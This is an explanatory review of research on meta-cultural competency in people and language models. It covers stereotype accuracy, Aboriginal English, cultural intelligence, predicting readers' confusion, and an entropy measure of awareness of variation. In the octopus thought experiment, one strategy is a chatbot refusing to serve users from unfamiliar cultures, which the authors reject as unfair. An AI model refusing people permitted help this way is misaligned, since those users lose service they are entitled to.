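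The promotion scores show the same thing on a small scale. The American students' two estimates were wrong by 0.26 points on average and the Chinese students' by 0.25, but only the Chinese students knew which culture scored higher. They underestimated both cultures' scores, so their errors largely cancelled out in the comparison, while the Americans underestimated one culture's score and overestimated the other's.

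Variational awareness depends mainly on the second skill, applied across many cultures rather than two. The linguist Farzad Sharifian included variational awareness in his definition of meta-cultural competence. Leung and colleagues didn't test the skill across that many cultures. They also didn't compare meta-knowledge with a measure of primary knowledge, so their studies can't show that the two are separate competences.

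People's beliefs about national character suggest that large comparisons are hard to get right. In *National Character Does Not Reflect Mean Personality Trait Levels in 49 Cultures*, Terracciano, Abdel-Khalek and colleagues (2005) asked 3,989 people, mostly students, to describe the typical member of their own culture on 30 scales, such as anxious or calm. They compared the averages with personality test scores from 25,732 people who rated themselves and 11,479 people who were rated by someone who knew them.

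If the descriptions were accurate, cultures that describe themselves as calm would also have people who score as calmer on the tests. Across 70 correlations, one for each combination of trait and type of test, the median was 0.04, which is almost no relationship. The average ratings were very consistent between men and women and between universities in the same country, so the raters weren't answering at random. People in a culture largely shared the same inaccurate picture of themselves.

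The descriptions also exaggerated the differences between cultures. German-speaking Swiss people described their typical compatriot as 28 points more conscientious than Indonesians described theirs, on a scale where 10 points is one standard deviation. When acquaintances rated individuals, no two cultures differed by more than 8 points on this trait. The questionnaires were not identical, so the two gaps are only roughly comparable. Each rater also described only their own culture and the typical American, so the 28-point gap doesn't measure how much any one person thinks cultures vary.

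Critics replied that the personality tests might be misleading. A Swiss student may compare herself with other Swiss people and so rate herself only moderately conscientious. McCrae, Chan and colleagues (2013), in *The Inaccuracy of National Character Stereotypes*, answered that if everyone did this, all countries would have the same average. But averages differ, and countries that score high on a trait in one study tend to score high in others that used different raters. Such comparisons could shrink the differences between countries, which might explain part of the gap between 28 points and 8. But shrinking them would not change which countries score higher, so it doesn't explain a correlation near zero.

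McCrae and colleagues also collected new descriptions from 3,323 people in 26 cultures, and these were again only weakly related to the tests. The stereotypes also implied strange similarities between countries. In a passage quoted by Discover, the paper says that they would make Canadians much more like Indians than like Americans.

Real personality differences between countries seem to be small. Kajonius and Mac Giolla (2017), in *Personality traits across countries*, found this in a survey of 130,602 people in 22 countries. The survey was online and in English, so it may have left out the people who differ most.

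Personality may be unusually hard to judge, since nobody can look up a country's average calmness the way they can look up which days are its weekend. Even so, McCrae and colleagues report that stereotypes about the personalities of men and women, or of old and young people, are fairly accurate. This may be because most people deal with both sexes and all ages every day, but few have met many Swiss people and many Indonesians.

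### What people stress about their culture, and what models stress

The closest counterpart for language models is *Cultural Authenticity* (van Liemt, Davani and colleagues, 2026), which compared what people in nine countries consider important about their own culture with what models mention when describing those countries.

The human data came from a survey that asked people which "cultural artifacts, practices or other attributes" they considered most important. People answered in their own words. One person in Germany wrote "Berlin wall", and someone in Brazil mentioned accents. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the answers into eleven categories, plus "other". The researchers checked 258 of its labelled answers and found 97% of the labels correct. For each country, they then calculated the share of labels in each category. These are some of the results, in percent:

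| Category | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and physical spaces | 45.2 | Brazil, 31.7 | Japan, 55.6 |
| Social practices and customs | 14.2 | Italy, 6.6 | Indonesia, 21.3 |
| Food | 7.2 | India, 1.4 | France, 14.3 |
| Values, norms, beliefs and morality | 6.7 | Mexico, 2.0 | Brazil, 11.6 |
| Communication | 6.2 | India, 0.6 | South Korea, 13.7 |
| Religious rituals | 3.4 | South Korea, 0.8 | India, 9.9 |

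The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all now old. Each wrote 425 replies per country, five for each of 85 prompts such as "Tell me everything you know about [country]." Van Liemt and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to record which categories each reply mentioned, then calculated the shares as before.

GPT-4o's profiles matched people's answers best in France, Italy and Mexico, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's did in the other six countries. Claude 3.5 Haiku's matched them least. GPT-4o and Claude matched people less well in countries that were culturally further from the United States, although this trend is uncertain with only nine countries. Gemini showed no clear trend. The models also made nearly the same errors, measured as the differences between their shares and people's, with correlations of about 0.97 between models.

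Van Liemt and colleagues conclude that the models share a bias from similar training data. They compare it to a tourist's view, which focuses on what is exotic and misses the social norms and priorities of the people who live there.

The method alone could produce much of this result. A person answering the survey might name one or two things, while a model asked for everything it knows will probably mention most categories. Each category counts at most once per reply, so if a model mentions *k* categories on average, no category's share can exceed 1/*k*. To match the average of 45% for architecture, a model could mention at most about two categories per reply. A model that mentioned all eleven every time would get 9% for each.

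Three models that did this would make identical errors, with a correlation of exactly 1, whatever they knew about the countries. Van Liemt and colleagues describe the models' output as a flattened, encyclopedic list, so the correlation of 0.97 may be mostly due to all three models writing long answers.

The labelling instructions could widen the gap. The published prompt for survey answers asks for the one best category, while the prompt for models' replies asks for every category that applies. But some survey answers in the paper have several labels, so the researchers may have used a different prompt for them than the one published.

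The comparison with tourists is also doubtful, because people's answers were mostly about buildings and places, including the Colosseum and the temple of Borobudur. Values made up only 6.7% of their labels, less than the 9% that an even split across categories would give. The survey question may have encouraged answers about buildings and places by mentioning artifacts first. Van Liemt and colleagues acknowledge that people and models received different questions, and say they wanted the models' prompts to resemble what real users ask.

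The scores also measure how well a model's profile matches people's answers within each country, not whether the profile changes correctly from one country to the next. Architecture was the largest category in all nine countries, so a model that gave the same profile for each could score well as long as architecture came first.

A test closer to Leung and colleagues' would ask models to estimate the shares directly, such as how much of what people in France, India or South Korea say about their culture is about food. Researchers could then score the accuracy of each country's estimate separately from the accuracy of the estimated differences between countries. A model that answered 7% for all nine countries would be off by only about 4 percentage points on average, but it would miss that food's share is ten times as large in France as in India.

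## Different Englishes and book reviews: noticing, explaining and asking about difference

Speakers adjust to what a listener knows only if they think the listener might not understand. Someone describing an obscure building will usually consider this possibility, but it is easier to miss when two fluent English speakers use the same everyday word for different things.

*"Glocalisation" of the English Language* (Sharifian, 2016) gives examples from Aboriginal English, which many Aboriginal Australians speak. One woman said of a trip to another community, "They wanted to smoke me when I went up north." People there wanted to rub smoke from plants on her body to welcome her and protect her from evil spirits. Another speaker said that someone must be "singing" a woman who was ill. Singing someone means chanting over them in a ritual, usually to harm them but sometimes to make them fall in love.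 "Mum" can mean a mother's sister as well as a mother.

Most English speakers don't talk about smoking or singing a person, so those phrases sound odd enough to make a listener ask about them. "Mum" sounds ordinary, so a listener has little reason to ask. Suppose a nurse asks an Aboriginal teenager about illness in the family, and she answers, "My mum had breast cancer." The girl means her aunt, but the nurse writes down that it was her mother, and neither of them notices the misunderstanding. This matters because breast cancer in a mother raises a woman's own risk more than breast cancer in an aunt.

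### What each strategy would do

In 2013, Sharifian called the skill of handling such differences metacultural competence. Saha and colleagues summarise it as having three parts. Variation awareness is mostly knowing that other people's practices, beliefs and expressions may differ drastically from one's own. Explication strategy is a conscious effort to explain ideas the other person may not know. Negotiation strategy is asking for clarification when an expression may mean more than is immediately apparent.

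The replies in this table are invented:

| Phrase | What a stranger might think | Explication by the speaker | Negotiation by the listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| "They wanted to smoke me." | They offered her a cigarette. | "With smoke from leaves, to keep bad spirits away." | "What were they going to do?" |
| "Someone must be singing her." | Someone is trying to cheer her up. | "I mean singing to make her ill." | "What is the singing for?" |
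| "My mum had breast cancer." | Her birth mother had it. | "My mum's sister, that is. We call her mum too." | "Is that the mum who gave birth to you?" |

Variation awareness has no column because nobody hears it, but it is what makes either person think of speaking up.

The nurse can ask her question without knowing anything about Aboriginal families, as long as she suspects that people use "mum" for different relatives. This is a good reason to treat awareness of variation as separate from cultural knowledge. However, she can't question every word, so she also needs a sense of which words are likely to vary. Words for relatives vary a lot in meaning between cultures, while words for numbers hardly do. People probably learn this from examples, which are facts about particular cultures.

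Sharifian's advice to English teachers fits this view. He recommends introducing learners to many varieties of English so they understand that one language can express different systems of cultural ideas. He cites a 1997 estimate that over 80% of communication in English is between non-native speakers. But he argues from examples and doesn't test whether such lessons help learners with a variety they have never encountered.

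Saha and colleagues changed Sharifian's scheme when they applied it to models. Sharifian's speaker explains her own meaning, while their chatbot states its assumptions about the user's culture. They also want the chatbot to ask the user for as little information as possible. Sharifian's variation awareness, at least in their summary, doesn't require estimating how common each answer is.

### Meanings that only some of the group share

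The nurse could also make the opposite mistake. If she learns that "mum" can mean an aunt, she might assume that every Aboriginal patient uses it this way. Sharifian warns against this, because cultural ideas are "heterogeneously distributed" across a group. People work them out by talking to each other, and not everyone ends up with the same version.

People who use "mum" broadly don't use it for every aunt. Whether they call an aunt "mum" depends on her part in the child's upbringing, her standing in the family and her age relative to the child's parents. Some categories also belong more to one generation than another. Younger Singaporeans with a Western-style education use "aunty" for a middle-aged or older woman who they think has had little schooling and is rather old-fashioned. The women themselves might describe the category differently.

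A rule about what a group means by a word is therefore only a starting point. It gives the nurse a reason to ask which relative had cancer, but she still has to learn the answer from the patient.

### Cultural intelligence

Management researchers have tried to measure a similar skill. Earley and Peterson (2004) wrote that by far the most common way to prepare people to work across cultures was to teach them about specific countries and their values. Such training is of limited use to a manager who works with a team from six countries or moves every year.

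An alternative is to train cultural intelligence, which Earley and Ang defined in 2003 as the capability to function effectively in culturally diverse settings. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire covering four factors: knowledge, metacognition, motivation and behaviour. Ang and colleagues (2007) defined the metacognitive factor, or cultural metacognition, as the mental processes by which people acquire, understand and adjust their cultural knowledge. Mor, Morris and Joh (2013) give both definitions in *Identifying and Training Adaptive Cross-Cultural Management Skills* and test what cultural metacognition does in practice.

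The split between knowledge and metacognition resembles the one between cultural knowledge and meta-cultural competency, but cultural metacognition is closer to preparing for a conversation and adjusting during it than to judging how much cultures vary. One statement on the questionnaire is "I develop action plans for interacting with people from a different culture." Others include the phrase "my cultural knowledge", so people who know little about other cultures may find it hard to agree with them, even if they are careful.

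### Five studies of managers and students

In Mor and colleagues' first study, 200 American MBA students filled in the questionnaire before their course began. After two months of teamwork, 305 classmates from other countries rated them. Students scored 0.20 points higher on cooperation for each extra point of self-rated metacognition, but self-rated knowledge made no difference.

The classmates also rated how well each student understood other people's perspectives, and this accounted for most of the link. Mor and colleagues call this "cultural perspective taking", although none of the five statements mentions culture. They argue that it is distinct from cooperation because a statistical model that treats them as two qualities fits the ratings better than one that combines them. But the published measures of misfit are almost identical, at 35.15 and 35.16. Unless one of these is a misprint,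 the classmates may have given people they liked high ratings on everything.

The other four studies were experiments. Mor and colleagues asked a random group of participants to write a few sentences about a foreign counterpart's interests and concerns, given where that person lived and worked. The control group wrote nothing.

In three of the experiments, the participant plays an American manager who has to decide whether to run adverts attacking a Chinese rival's detergent. If neither company attacks, each earns $1 million. If only one does, it earns $2 million and the other loses $2 million. If both do, each loses $1 million. In the remaining experiment, students who are about to negotiate with a Japanese company predict whether its negotiator will be cooperative.

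| Study | Participants | Effect of the writing task |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 107 American adults | Odds of cooperating about 2.5 times as high (p about .05) |
| 2 | 57 MBA students, none Chinese | Odds of cooperating about 4.2 times as high |
| 3A | 76 American MBA students | No overall effect on predictions; students low in metacognition expected more cooperation |
| 3B | 76 white American adults | Odds of cooperating about 2.9 times as high, with the effect only among people low in metacognition |

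The writing task taught participants nothing about China or Japan, so they must have used beliefs they already had. The task works like a hint that two groups may differ, without saying how, which the SAGE benchmark doesn't give models. The results suggest that people can have beliefs about a culture but not use them until prompted.

They don't show that those beliefs were right. Li Hong, the Chinese manager, is fictional, so participants may just have applied a stereotype that Chinese managers are cooperative. In the negotiation study, Mor and colleagues scored "don't know" the same as "competitive", so students who admitted they were unsure couldn't score well. Writing about any rival's point of view, foreign or not, might also have made people more cooperative, since the control group had no writing task.

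Perspective taking doesn't always lead to cooperation, either. Mor and colleagues cite another study in which East Asian negotiators became more self-interested after taking the perspective of North Americans. How people act after considering someone's culture seems to depend on what they believe about it, as it did for the students in Leung and colleagues' study who recalled persuading their friends.

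Critics also object that scales of cultural intelligence rely largely on self-report. Mor and colleagues accept that people have a limited ability to observe their own thinking, but reply that self-ratings tend to agree with other people's ratings. Their first study partly supports this, because the classmates' ratings were independent of what the students said about themselves.

The objection is more serious for the comparison between knowledge and metacognition. If students are bad at judging how much they know, their knowledge scores won't predict much, even if real knowledge is useful. Nobody tested the participants on facts about China or Japan, so we can't conclude from these studies that metacognition matters more than knowledge.

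### What readers of book reviews don't understand

A model that explains a text to foreign readers also has to guess what they won't understand. In *Reading between the Lines*, Saha, Pandey and colleagues (2025) tested this on 57 English Goodreads reviews of books from Ethiopia, India and the United States. Fifty people (8 from India, 22 from Mexico and 20 from the United States) highlighted anything they found hard to understand. GPT-4o then sorted the highlighted phrases into cultural and non-cultural ones.

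Indian readers often highlighted references to Al Gore and Hemingway's Lost Generation. Mexican and American readers had trouble with "topper from engineering institute", an Indian expression for someone who came top of the class.

In 83% of the reviews, at least one reader highlighted something that GPT-4o classified as cultural. Saha and colleagues calculate this as 50 out of 60 reviews, though they give the total as 57 elsewhere. They used only reviews in which GPT-3.5 had already found something unfamiliar, so the figure isn't an estimate for Goodreads as a whole. About eleven people read each review, and one highlight was enough to count. People highlighted a cultural phrase in 33% of their readings, which is the more useful figure for an individual reader.

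Readers also struggled with reviews of books from their own country. Indians highlighted something in 57% of the reviews of Indian books and 70% of the reviews of American books. Americans did so in 43% of the reviews of American books and 55% of the reviews of Indian books. All three groups had the least trouble with reviews of Ethiopian books, perhaps because a reviewer needn't come from the same country as the author. One reviewer of Abraham Verghese's novel *Cutting for Stone* complains about flat characters and overly clinical descriptions of medical procedures, which have little to do with Ethiopia.

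### How GPT-4o did

Saha and colleagues told GPT-4o to act as a cultural mediator for a well-educated reader who liked either fiction or non-fiction and had grown up in a city in one of the three countries. They asked it to list phrases the reader might not understand because of their culture. GPT-4o can surely identify Al Gore, for example, but it had to judge whether an Indian reader could. Explication depends on this judgement, because a speaker needs to explain what the listener doesn't know without tediously explaining everything.

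They scored the lists with two measures, treating the phrases that readers highlighted and GPT-4o classified as cultural as the correct answers. Precision is the share of the phrases on the model's list that are correct. Recall is the share of the correct phrases that are on the model's list. Suppose readers highlighted 26 cultural phrases, and the model listed 35 phrases, including 17 of those 26. Then

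precision = 17 / 35 ≈ 49%

recall = 17 / 26 ≈ 65%

GPT-4o's scores were close to these. In this example, it would explain 18 phrases that nobody had marked as culturally difficult and leave 9 difficult ones unexplained. A model could reach 100% recall by listing every phrase in the review, but its precision would be very low.

Some of the apparent false alarms were probably good guesses. When Saha and colleagues pooled all the readers' responses, GPT-4o's lists included 96 phrases that someone had found difficult, but the sorting step had labelled 26 of these non-cultural. For example, GPT-4o correctly predicted that "topper" would cause trouble, but got no credit because GPT-4o, which also did the sorting, had labelled the word non-cultural. The labels are also inconsistent. The title of an Indian novel, *The Oath of the Vayuputras*, is labelled cultural in one of the paper's tables and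 non-cultural in another.

Further false alarms arise because only about four people from each country read each review on average. If a quarter of Indians don't understand a phrase, the chance that none of four Indian readers highlights it is 0.75⁴, or about 32%. The model would then lose precision for listing the phrase, even though millions of people would need it explained.

Readers from the same country also rarely highlighted the same things. Their agreement on cultural phrases was between 0.11 and 0.14, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. No model could predict such varied responses from a reader's country and taste in books alone. To judge whether 49% and 65% are poor scores, we would need to know how well a person from India could predict what other Indians don't understand.

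A pilot suggests that people would find this hard. When Saha and colleagues asked six researchers to mark what they didn't understand because of their culture, the researchers had difficulty generalising about their own culture. In the main study, participants therefore marked anything they personally found hard to understand, while GPT-4o still had to answer the harder question.

### One list for everyone?

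Saha and colleagues take the fairly high recall as a sign of variational awareness, but GPT-4o could have got similar scores by listing the same obscure-looking phrases for every reader. Most of the 15 most-highlighted phrases were hard for readers from all three countries, and recall was about the same for each country. GPT-4o's lists for fiction and non-fiction readers also overlapped more than the real readers' highlights did, so it may not have tailored them much.

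Researchers could check this by testing how well GPT-4o's list for Indian readers predicts what Americans highlighted. If it did as well as the list for Americans, GPT-4o wouldn't be taking the country into account. A clearly worse result would show that the lists reflect some of the difference in what readers in the two countries find familiar.

The same data could help separate this ability from knowledge of facts. GPT-4o also wrote a short explanation of each phrase, but Saha and colleagues don't report how many were correct. If a model could explain "topper" correctly but didn't foresee that Mexicans would need the explanation, it would know the fact but lack this ability.

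### Newer models on related tasks

GPT-4o is now an old model, and the closest results for newer models come from somewhat different tasks. In *JuICE* (2026), where models looked for cultural errors in texts, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did best, with F1 scores of 0.51 and 0.50. F1 combines precision and recall as MSQA's F combines its two percentages. GPT-4o's scores on the book reviews would give an F1 of about 0.56, but that doesn't show it is a better model, because predicting confusion is a different task from finding errors. The models in *JuICE* had particular trouble with errors of "cultural missingness", and even the strongest found only 19% to 31% of them.

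Scores on such tasks also depend heavily on what counts as a match. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), people and a language model marked cultural passages in AI-generated stories for five African communities. The model's F1 was 0.09 if it had to mark exactly the same words as people, 0.22 if some overlap was enough, and 0.46 if it only had to identify the same type of cultural content. People tended to mark short phrases like "fried dough", while the model marked whole sentences. Agreement between human annotators on where passages began and ended was only 0.42. The Goodreads study used a looser rule, counting phrases as a match if software rated their meanings as similar enough.

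None of these tasks requires a model to ask questions. *CC-Mediation* (2026) comes closer to Sharifian's negotiation. A model reads a conversation between two people from different cultures who are having difficulty, then writes one to four sentences to help them. Another model rates the reply from 1 to 5 for how well it carries out a predefined type of mediation. A reply can therefore score 5 even if the two people would still misunderstand each other.

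## Which side of the road: a proposal to measure awareness of variation

The experiments on landmarks, negotiations and book reviews cover parts of meta-cultural competency, but none measures whether a model knows how much answers vary across countries. Saha and colleagues proposed such a measure in 2025, in the position paper that brought the term into language-model research. They drew on Sharifian's account of intercultural conversation and Leung and colleagues' work on meta-knowledge, and made their case with a story about an octopus.

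### The octopus and the newcomers

The story extends a 2020 thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. An octopus taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to predict the islanders' messages so well that it can cut the cable and answer in place of one of them. But it knows nothing about the world above water, so when the other islander asks for help with a bear attack, its reply is useless.

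In the new version, a storm strands two pairs of friends, with one member of each pair on island A and the other on island B. The pairs take turns using the telegraph, and each has its own topics and style. The octopus learns both pairs' habits, cuts the cable and poses as the friends on island B. Then another shipwreck leaves a newcomer, A3, on island A, and the islanders ask whether A3's friend B3 is on the other island. The octopus has never read a message between A3 and B3. The pairs stand for cultures, the octopus for a language model, and A3 for a user from a culture that the model hasn't encountered.

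Saha and colleagues consider four strategies. One is for the octopus to say that B3 isn't there, which is like a chatbot refusing to serve people from unfamiliar cultures. They reject this strategy as unfair, and doubt that the octopus could choose it for a reason, since it doesn't understand what the messages mean on land.

It could also answer in the style of the pairs it knows. A3 would soon find the replies incoherent, though the islanders might blame the shipwreck for B3's confusion. As more pairs arrived and had the same experience, people would come to suspect the cable. Saha and colleagues compare this to how models make things up more often about under-represented cultures.

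The octopus could also reconnect the cable at fixed intervals, listen for a while and then go back to answering. This resembles retraining a model on new cultural data. But newcomers may arrive between reconnections.

Saha and colleagues recommend that the octopus reconnect the cable whenever the messages stop fitting the patterns it knows. The octopus has to notice the change, keep the conversation going in the meantime, and learn the new pair's habits from a few messages. They call this meta-cultural competency.

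The analogy is imperfect. The octopus is trying not to get caught, so it has to bluff to keep the conversation going. A chatbot can say that it doesn't know the user's culture and ask about it, which is what Saha and colleagues want real systems to do. The octopus can also listen to B3, if B3 survived, while a chatbot usually has only the user to learn from.

The premise of the original test is also disputed. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes how a simple linear transformation can line up a language model's numerical representations with those of a separate model trained on images. This suggests that text contains more information about the world than the octopus story assumes, which might weaken the claim that the octopus could have no reason to deny that B3 is there. The newcomers would still be a problem, because their habits aren't in anything the octopus has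 read.

### Does the long tail make collecting facts futile?

Saha and colleagues conclude from the story that collecting facts about more cultures will never be enough, because the list of small cultures is endless and those cultures keep changing. They add that almost everyone belongs to at least one group that the data covers badly. If someone belongs to 20 groups, and each has an independent 10% chance of being badly covered, the chance that at least one is badly covered is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

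However, a finite list of answers can cover an endless list of cultures. For example, dog lovers in Albuquerque drive on the right, like everyone else in New Mexico. A table of about 240 countries and territories gives the correct side of the road for nearly everyone in the world. The long tail of cultures is a bigger problem for questions like what to cook for breakfast, because the answer depends on region, religion and age.

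Change is also a bigger problem for some questions than others. Between 1919 and 1986, 34 territories switched from driving on the left to the right, about one every two years. A government has to tell drivers about such a switch well in advance, so even an octopus that listened on a fixed schedule would keep up. Nepal gave less notice of its new weekend, but a chatbot with web search could have found it within days.

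The recommended strategy also involves collecting facts. The octopus still learns how A3 and B3 talk, but it learns this from them, and later than it learned about the others. The story is therefore a good argument for learning during use as well as beforehand, but it doesn't show that learning beforehand is misguided. *Culture is Not Trivia* (2025) similarly criticises benchmarks that stay the same while culture evolves, but it recommends localisation (adapting a system to a particular community) as a more useful aim for much of this research.

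### Three replies about driving

To show what fact tests miss, Saha and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps people learn about other cultures. A user asks which side of the road people drive on in Kenya, and the chatbot answers "left", which is correct wherever the user lives.

Another user asks which side of the road people drive on, without naming a country, and the chatbot answers "right". That is true in about two-thirds of countries, but it could mislead someone in Nairobi, London or Tokyo.

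Finally, the chatbot answers the same question with "Most drive on the right, but some drive on the left." This is better, but Saha and colleagues ask whether it proves that the model is aware of the variation, and whether "Most drive on the left, but some drive on the right" would be equally acceptable. The second answer would be less acceptable because it gets the proportions backwards, although the user would still learn that the answer depends on the country.

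A chatbot can produce such a sentence without any sense of the proportions, so the proposal uses the model's probabilities instead. A model that is aware of the variation should split its probability between left and right when the question names no country, and put much more of it on one side when the question names one.

### From replies to a formula

Let *C* be the set of all countries and *D* the set of possible answers, here left and right. Cultural knowledge means knowing the fact function *f*ₖ, which gives the correct answer for each country. For example, *f*ₖ(Kenya) = left.

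A second function, *f*ᵥ, gives the entropy of the correct answers over any set of countries. Imagine picking a country at random from the set and asking which side people drive on there. If the set contains only Kenya, the answer is certain and the entropy is 0. If it contains all countries, about two-thirds of which drive on the right, the entropy is

*f*ᵥ(*C*) = −(⅔ log₂ ⅔ + ⅓ log₂ ⅓) ≈ 0.92 bits

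A model has its own entropy for each set, which researchers can estimate from its answer probabilities. In the full version of their measure, Saha and colleagues compare these entropies over every possible set of countries. Five countries form 31 non-empty sets, but 195 countries form about 5 × 10⁵⁸, so for simplicity they compare only the two extremes. If *H*(none) is the model's entropy when the question names no country, and *H*(*c*₁), *H*(*c*₂) and so on are its entropies when the question names each of *n* countries, then

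Δ = *H*(none) − [*H*(*c*₁) + *H*(*c*₂) + … + *H*(*c*ₙ)] / *n*

Delta is the average fall in entropy when the question names a country. The table shows Delta for six invented models, calculated using five countries. Each cell before the last column gives the probability, in percent, that the model assigns to "right". People drive on the left in Kenya and India, and on the right in the other three countries.

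| Model | No country | Kenya | India | China, Iran, US | Δ (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 67 | 1 | 1 | 99 | 0.84 |
| Confidently wrong about Kenya | 67 | 99 | 1 | 99 | 0.84 |
| Knows the facts but assumes "right" if no country is named | 99 | 1 | 1 | 99 | 0 |
| Parochial | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 0 |
| Ignorant | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Knows the proportions but not which countries | 67 | 67 | 67 | 67 | 0 |

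The informed model's entropy is 0.92 bits when the question names no country and 0.08 bits (a 99-to-1 split) when it names one, so delta is 0.84. The parochial model gives "right" the same high probability with or without a country, so its delta is 0. Delta is also 0 for the model that gives the correct side for each named country but doesn't account for the variation when the question names none, which is the failure that Saha and colleagues want to detect.

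The model that is wrong about Kenya scores as well as the informed one, and would even if it were wrong about all five countries. This is partly deliberate, since the measure is supposed to separate awareness of variation from knowledge of facts. A model whose probabilities implied that most countries drive on the left would also score the same, because swapping the probabilities of left and right doesn't change the entropy.

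The last row is a more serious problem. This model correctly estimates that about two-thirds of countries drive on the right but can't identify which ones. It would have good reason to ask users where they are, and dealing with unfamiliar cultures is the situation that matters most for meta-cultural competency. Yet its delta is 0, the same as the parochial model's, because a high delta requires confidence about individual countries, rightly or wrongly.

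Delta can also be negative. If a model is 99% sure of "right" when the question names no country but only 70% sure for Iran, its entropy rises from 0.08 to 0.88, and Iran contributes −0.80 to the average. The model's score drops even though it may have good reason to be less sure about Iran.

### Llama and 25 questions

Saha and colleagues tried the measure on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta released in 2024. They used *GeoMLAMA* (Yin, Bansal and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of questions about China, India, Iran, Kenya and the United States. People from these countries listed things that exist everywhere but vary by place, such as the colour of wedding dresses, and gave the answers for their own cultures. Yin and colleagues then surveyed people about their own countries and kept the answers that a majority supported. The survey received only 33 responses, fewer than seven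 per country on average.

Some questions have more than one accepted answer. For Iran's staple food, for example, both rice and bread are accepted. But keeping only the majority's answers removes most of the variation within a country. If 40% of Kenyans shower in the evening, the benchmark won't record it. The benchmark also has no questions like the one about the length of the week, because Yin and colleagues chose topics on which the countries differ.

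Saha and colleagues removed the country names from the 125 English questions, which left 25 unconditioned questions. For example, "Which side do people usually keep when driving in Iran?" became "Which side do people usually keep when driving?" They asked the model for a one-word answer, took its score for the first token of each option, and applied the softmax to these scores.

The table gives the average delta for each country, with its standard deviation across the 25 questions. Directionality is the share of questions on which entropy fell, as it should, when the question named the country. Accuracy is the share of questions that the model answered correctly.

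| Country | Average delta (bits) | Standard deviation | Directionality | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | −0.023 | 0.494 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| India | −0.049 | 0.528 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Iran | −0.293 | 0.605 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Kenya | −0.114 | 0.665 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| US | 0.094 | 0.427 | 0.48 | 0.36 |

Naming the country made the model slightly less certain on average for every country except the United States. Entropy fell in only 50 of the 125 cases, fewer than the half expected by chance. By this measure, the model shows no general awareness of variation.

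The averages are very uncertain, though, because there are only 25 questions and the standard deviations are so large. The margin of error is about 0.25 bits for Iran and between 0.18 and 0.27 bits for the other countries, so only Iran's average is clearly different from zero. These margins are probably too narrow, because some questions overlap. For example, one asks whether the year comes before the month in dates, and another asks whether the month comes before the year.

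### What five countries can show

Saha and colleagues have too little data to establish their finding of "not much correlation" between accuracy and awareness of variation, which would be evidence that the two are separate competences. They compare only five countries, and accuracy ranges from 9 to 12 correct answers out of 25. The correlation between accuracy and directionality works out at about −0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.94 to 0.76, so the data are compatible with a strong correlation in either direction.

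Comparing countries may also be the wrong approach, since all five results come from one model. Researchers could instead check across the 125 questions whether entropy falls more when the model knows the answer. They could also compare many models to see whether some that know the same number of facts have different deltas.

The choice of countries also affects how much variation a model should predict. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that five countries don't give the true worldwide entropy. They still write that the model shows little awareness of variation in units of measurement, colours and food, and see this as a sign of strong bias towards certain cultures.

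Low entropy may be accurate for units of measurement. One of GeoMLAMA's five countries measures weight in pounds, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. If only three of the world's 195 countries did so, the worldwide entropy would be about 0.11 bits. A model that is nearly certain of "kilogram" when the question names no country would then look biased on GeoMLAMA but be fairly accurate about the world as a whole. A 2026 follow-up, *Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency*, covers 170 countries.

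### Ignorance that looks like awareness

High entropy can come from ignorance rather than awareness of variation, and low entropy can also have causes that have little to do with culture. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) reports that small models often give each token of a short answer a probability above 99.9%, even when the answer is wrong. A model that did this on every question would have a delta near zero, whatever it had learned about other countries. Llama's large standard deviations show that it was not always so certain, but such certainty may explain some of its low entropies.

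Asking for a one-word answer could also hide a model's awareness of variation. A well-informed model might answer "depends", but the calculation ignores any probability it gives to that word, because it isn't on the list of options. The calculation uses only the split between "left" and "right", which could be lopsided even if the model gave "depends" a 90% chance.

Some words are also more common than others. Yin and colleagues counted 1,040 places in English Wikipedia where "rice" occurs with "staple food", but only 33 for "bread". To correct for this, they take an answer's score when the question names a country and subtract its score when the question names none. They treat the model's response to the question without a country as a bias to remove, while Saha and colleagues treat it as half of the evidence for awareness. Saha and colleagues warn in a footnote that word frequency can distort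 the probabilities and that correcting for it is crucial, but their experiment uses the raw scores.

Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, analyse an existing measure of ambiguity with nearly the same formula as delta. The measure is the entropy of a model's answers to an unclear question, minus the average entropy once the question is clarified, for example by naming the country it is about. They prove that this measure can fail in two ways. If a model lacks knowledge and makes the same guess whatever the clarification, the measure is 0, as it is for the parochial model, even though the question is ambiguous. If a model gives different answers to clarifications that mean the same thing, the measure is positive even for a clear question.

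One important difference between the formulas is how they get the starting entropy. In the measure that Nahum and colleagues analyse, it comes from averaging the model's answers over all the clarifications. That entropy can never be lower than the average entropy with a clarification, so the measure can't be negative. Saha and colleagues instead ask the model a separate question that names no country, and its answer need not match the average of its answers for particular countries.

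Comparing the two starting entropies could help answer whether awareness of variation follows from knowing the facts. The invented model that knows the facts but assumes "right" when the question names no country is an example. Averaged over the five countries, its answers are about 60% "right", with an entropy of 0.97 bits. When the question names no country, its entropy is 0.08 bits. The model knows the facts for all five countries, so the gap of 0.89 bits comes from not using them. Saha and colleagues already collected the probabilities needed for this comparison.

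Nahum and colleagues propose measuring ambiguity without using answers. They ask a model to list the ways someone could understand a question, group those that mean the same, and calculate the entropy of the groups. For "Whose face is on the ten-dollar bill?" the list might include American, Canadian and Australian dollars. This would give credit to a model that knows that the side of the road people drive on varies by country but not which countries use which side. On three benchmarks, the method scored 63.3 at detecting ambiguous questions, only slightly better than the 60.9 of the best method that uses answers. Guessing would score 50. The method could also overstate cultural variation. For a question about the length of the week, a model could list 195 countries, even though the answer is seven days in all of them.

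### Models that hide their probabilities

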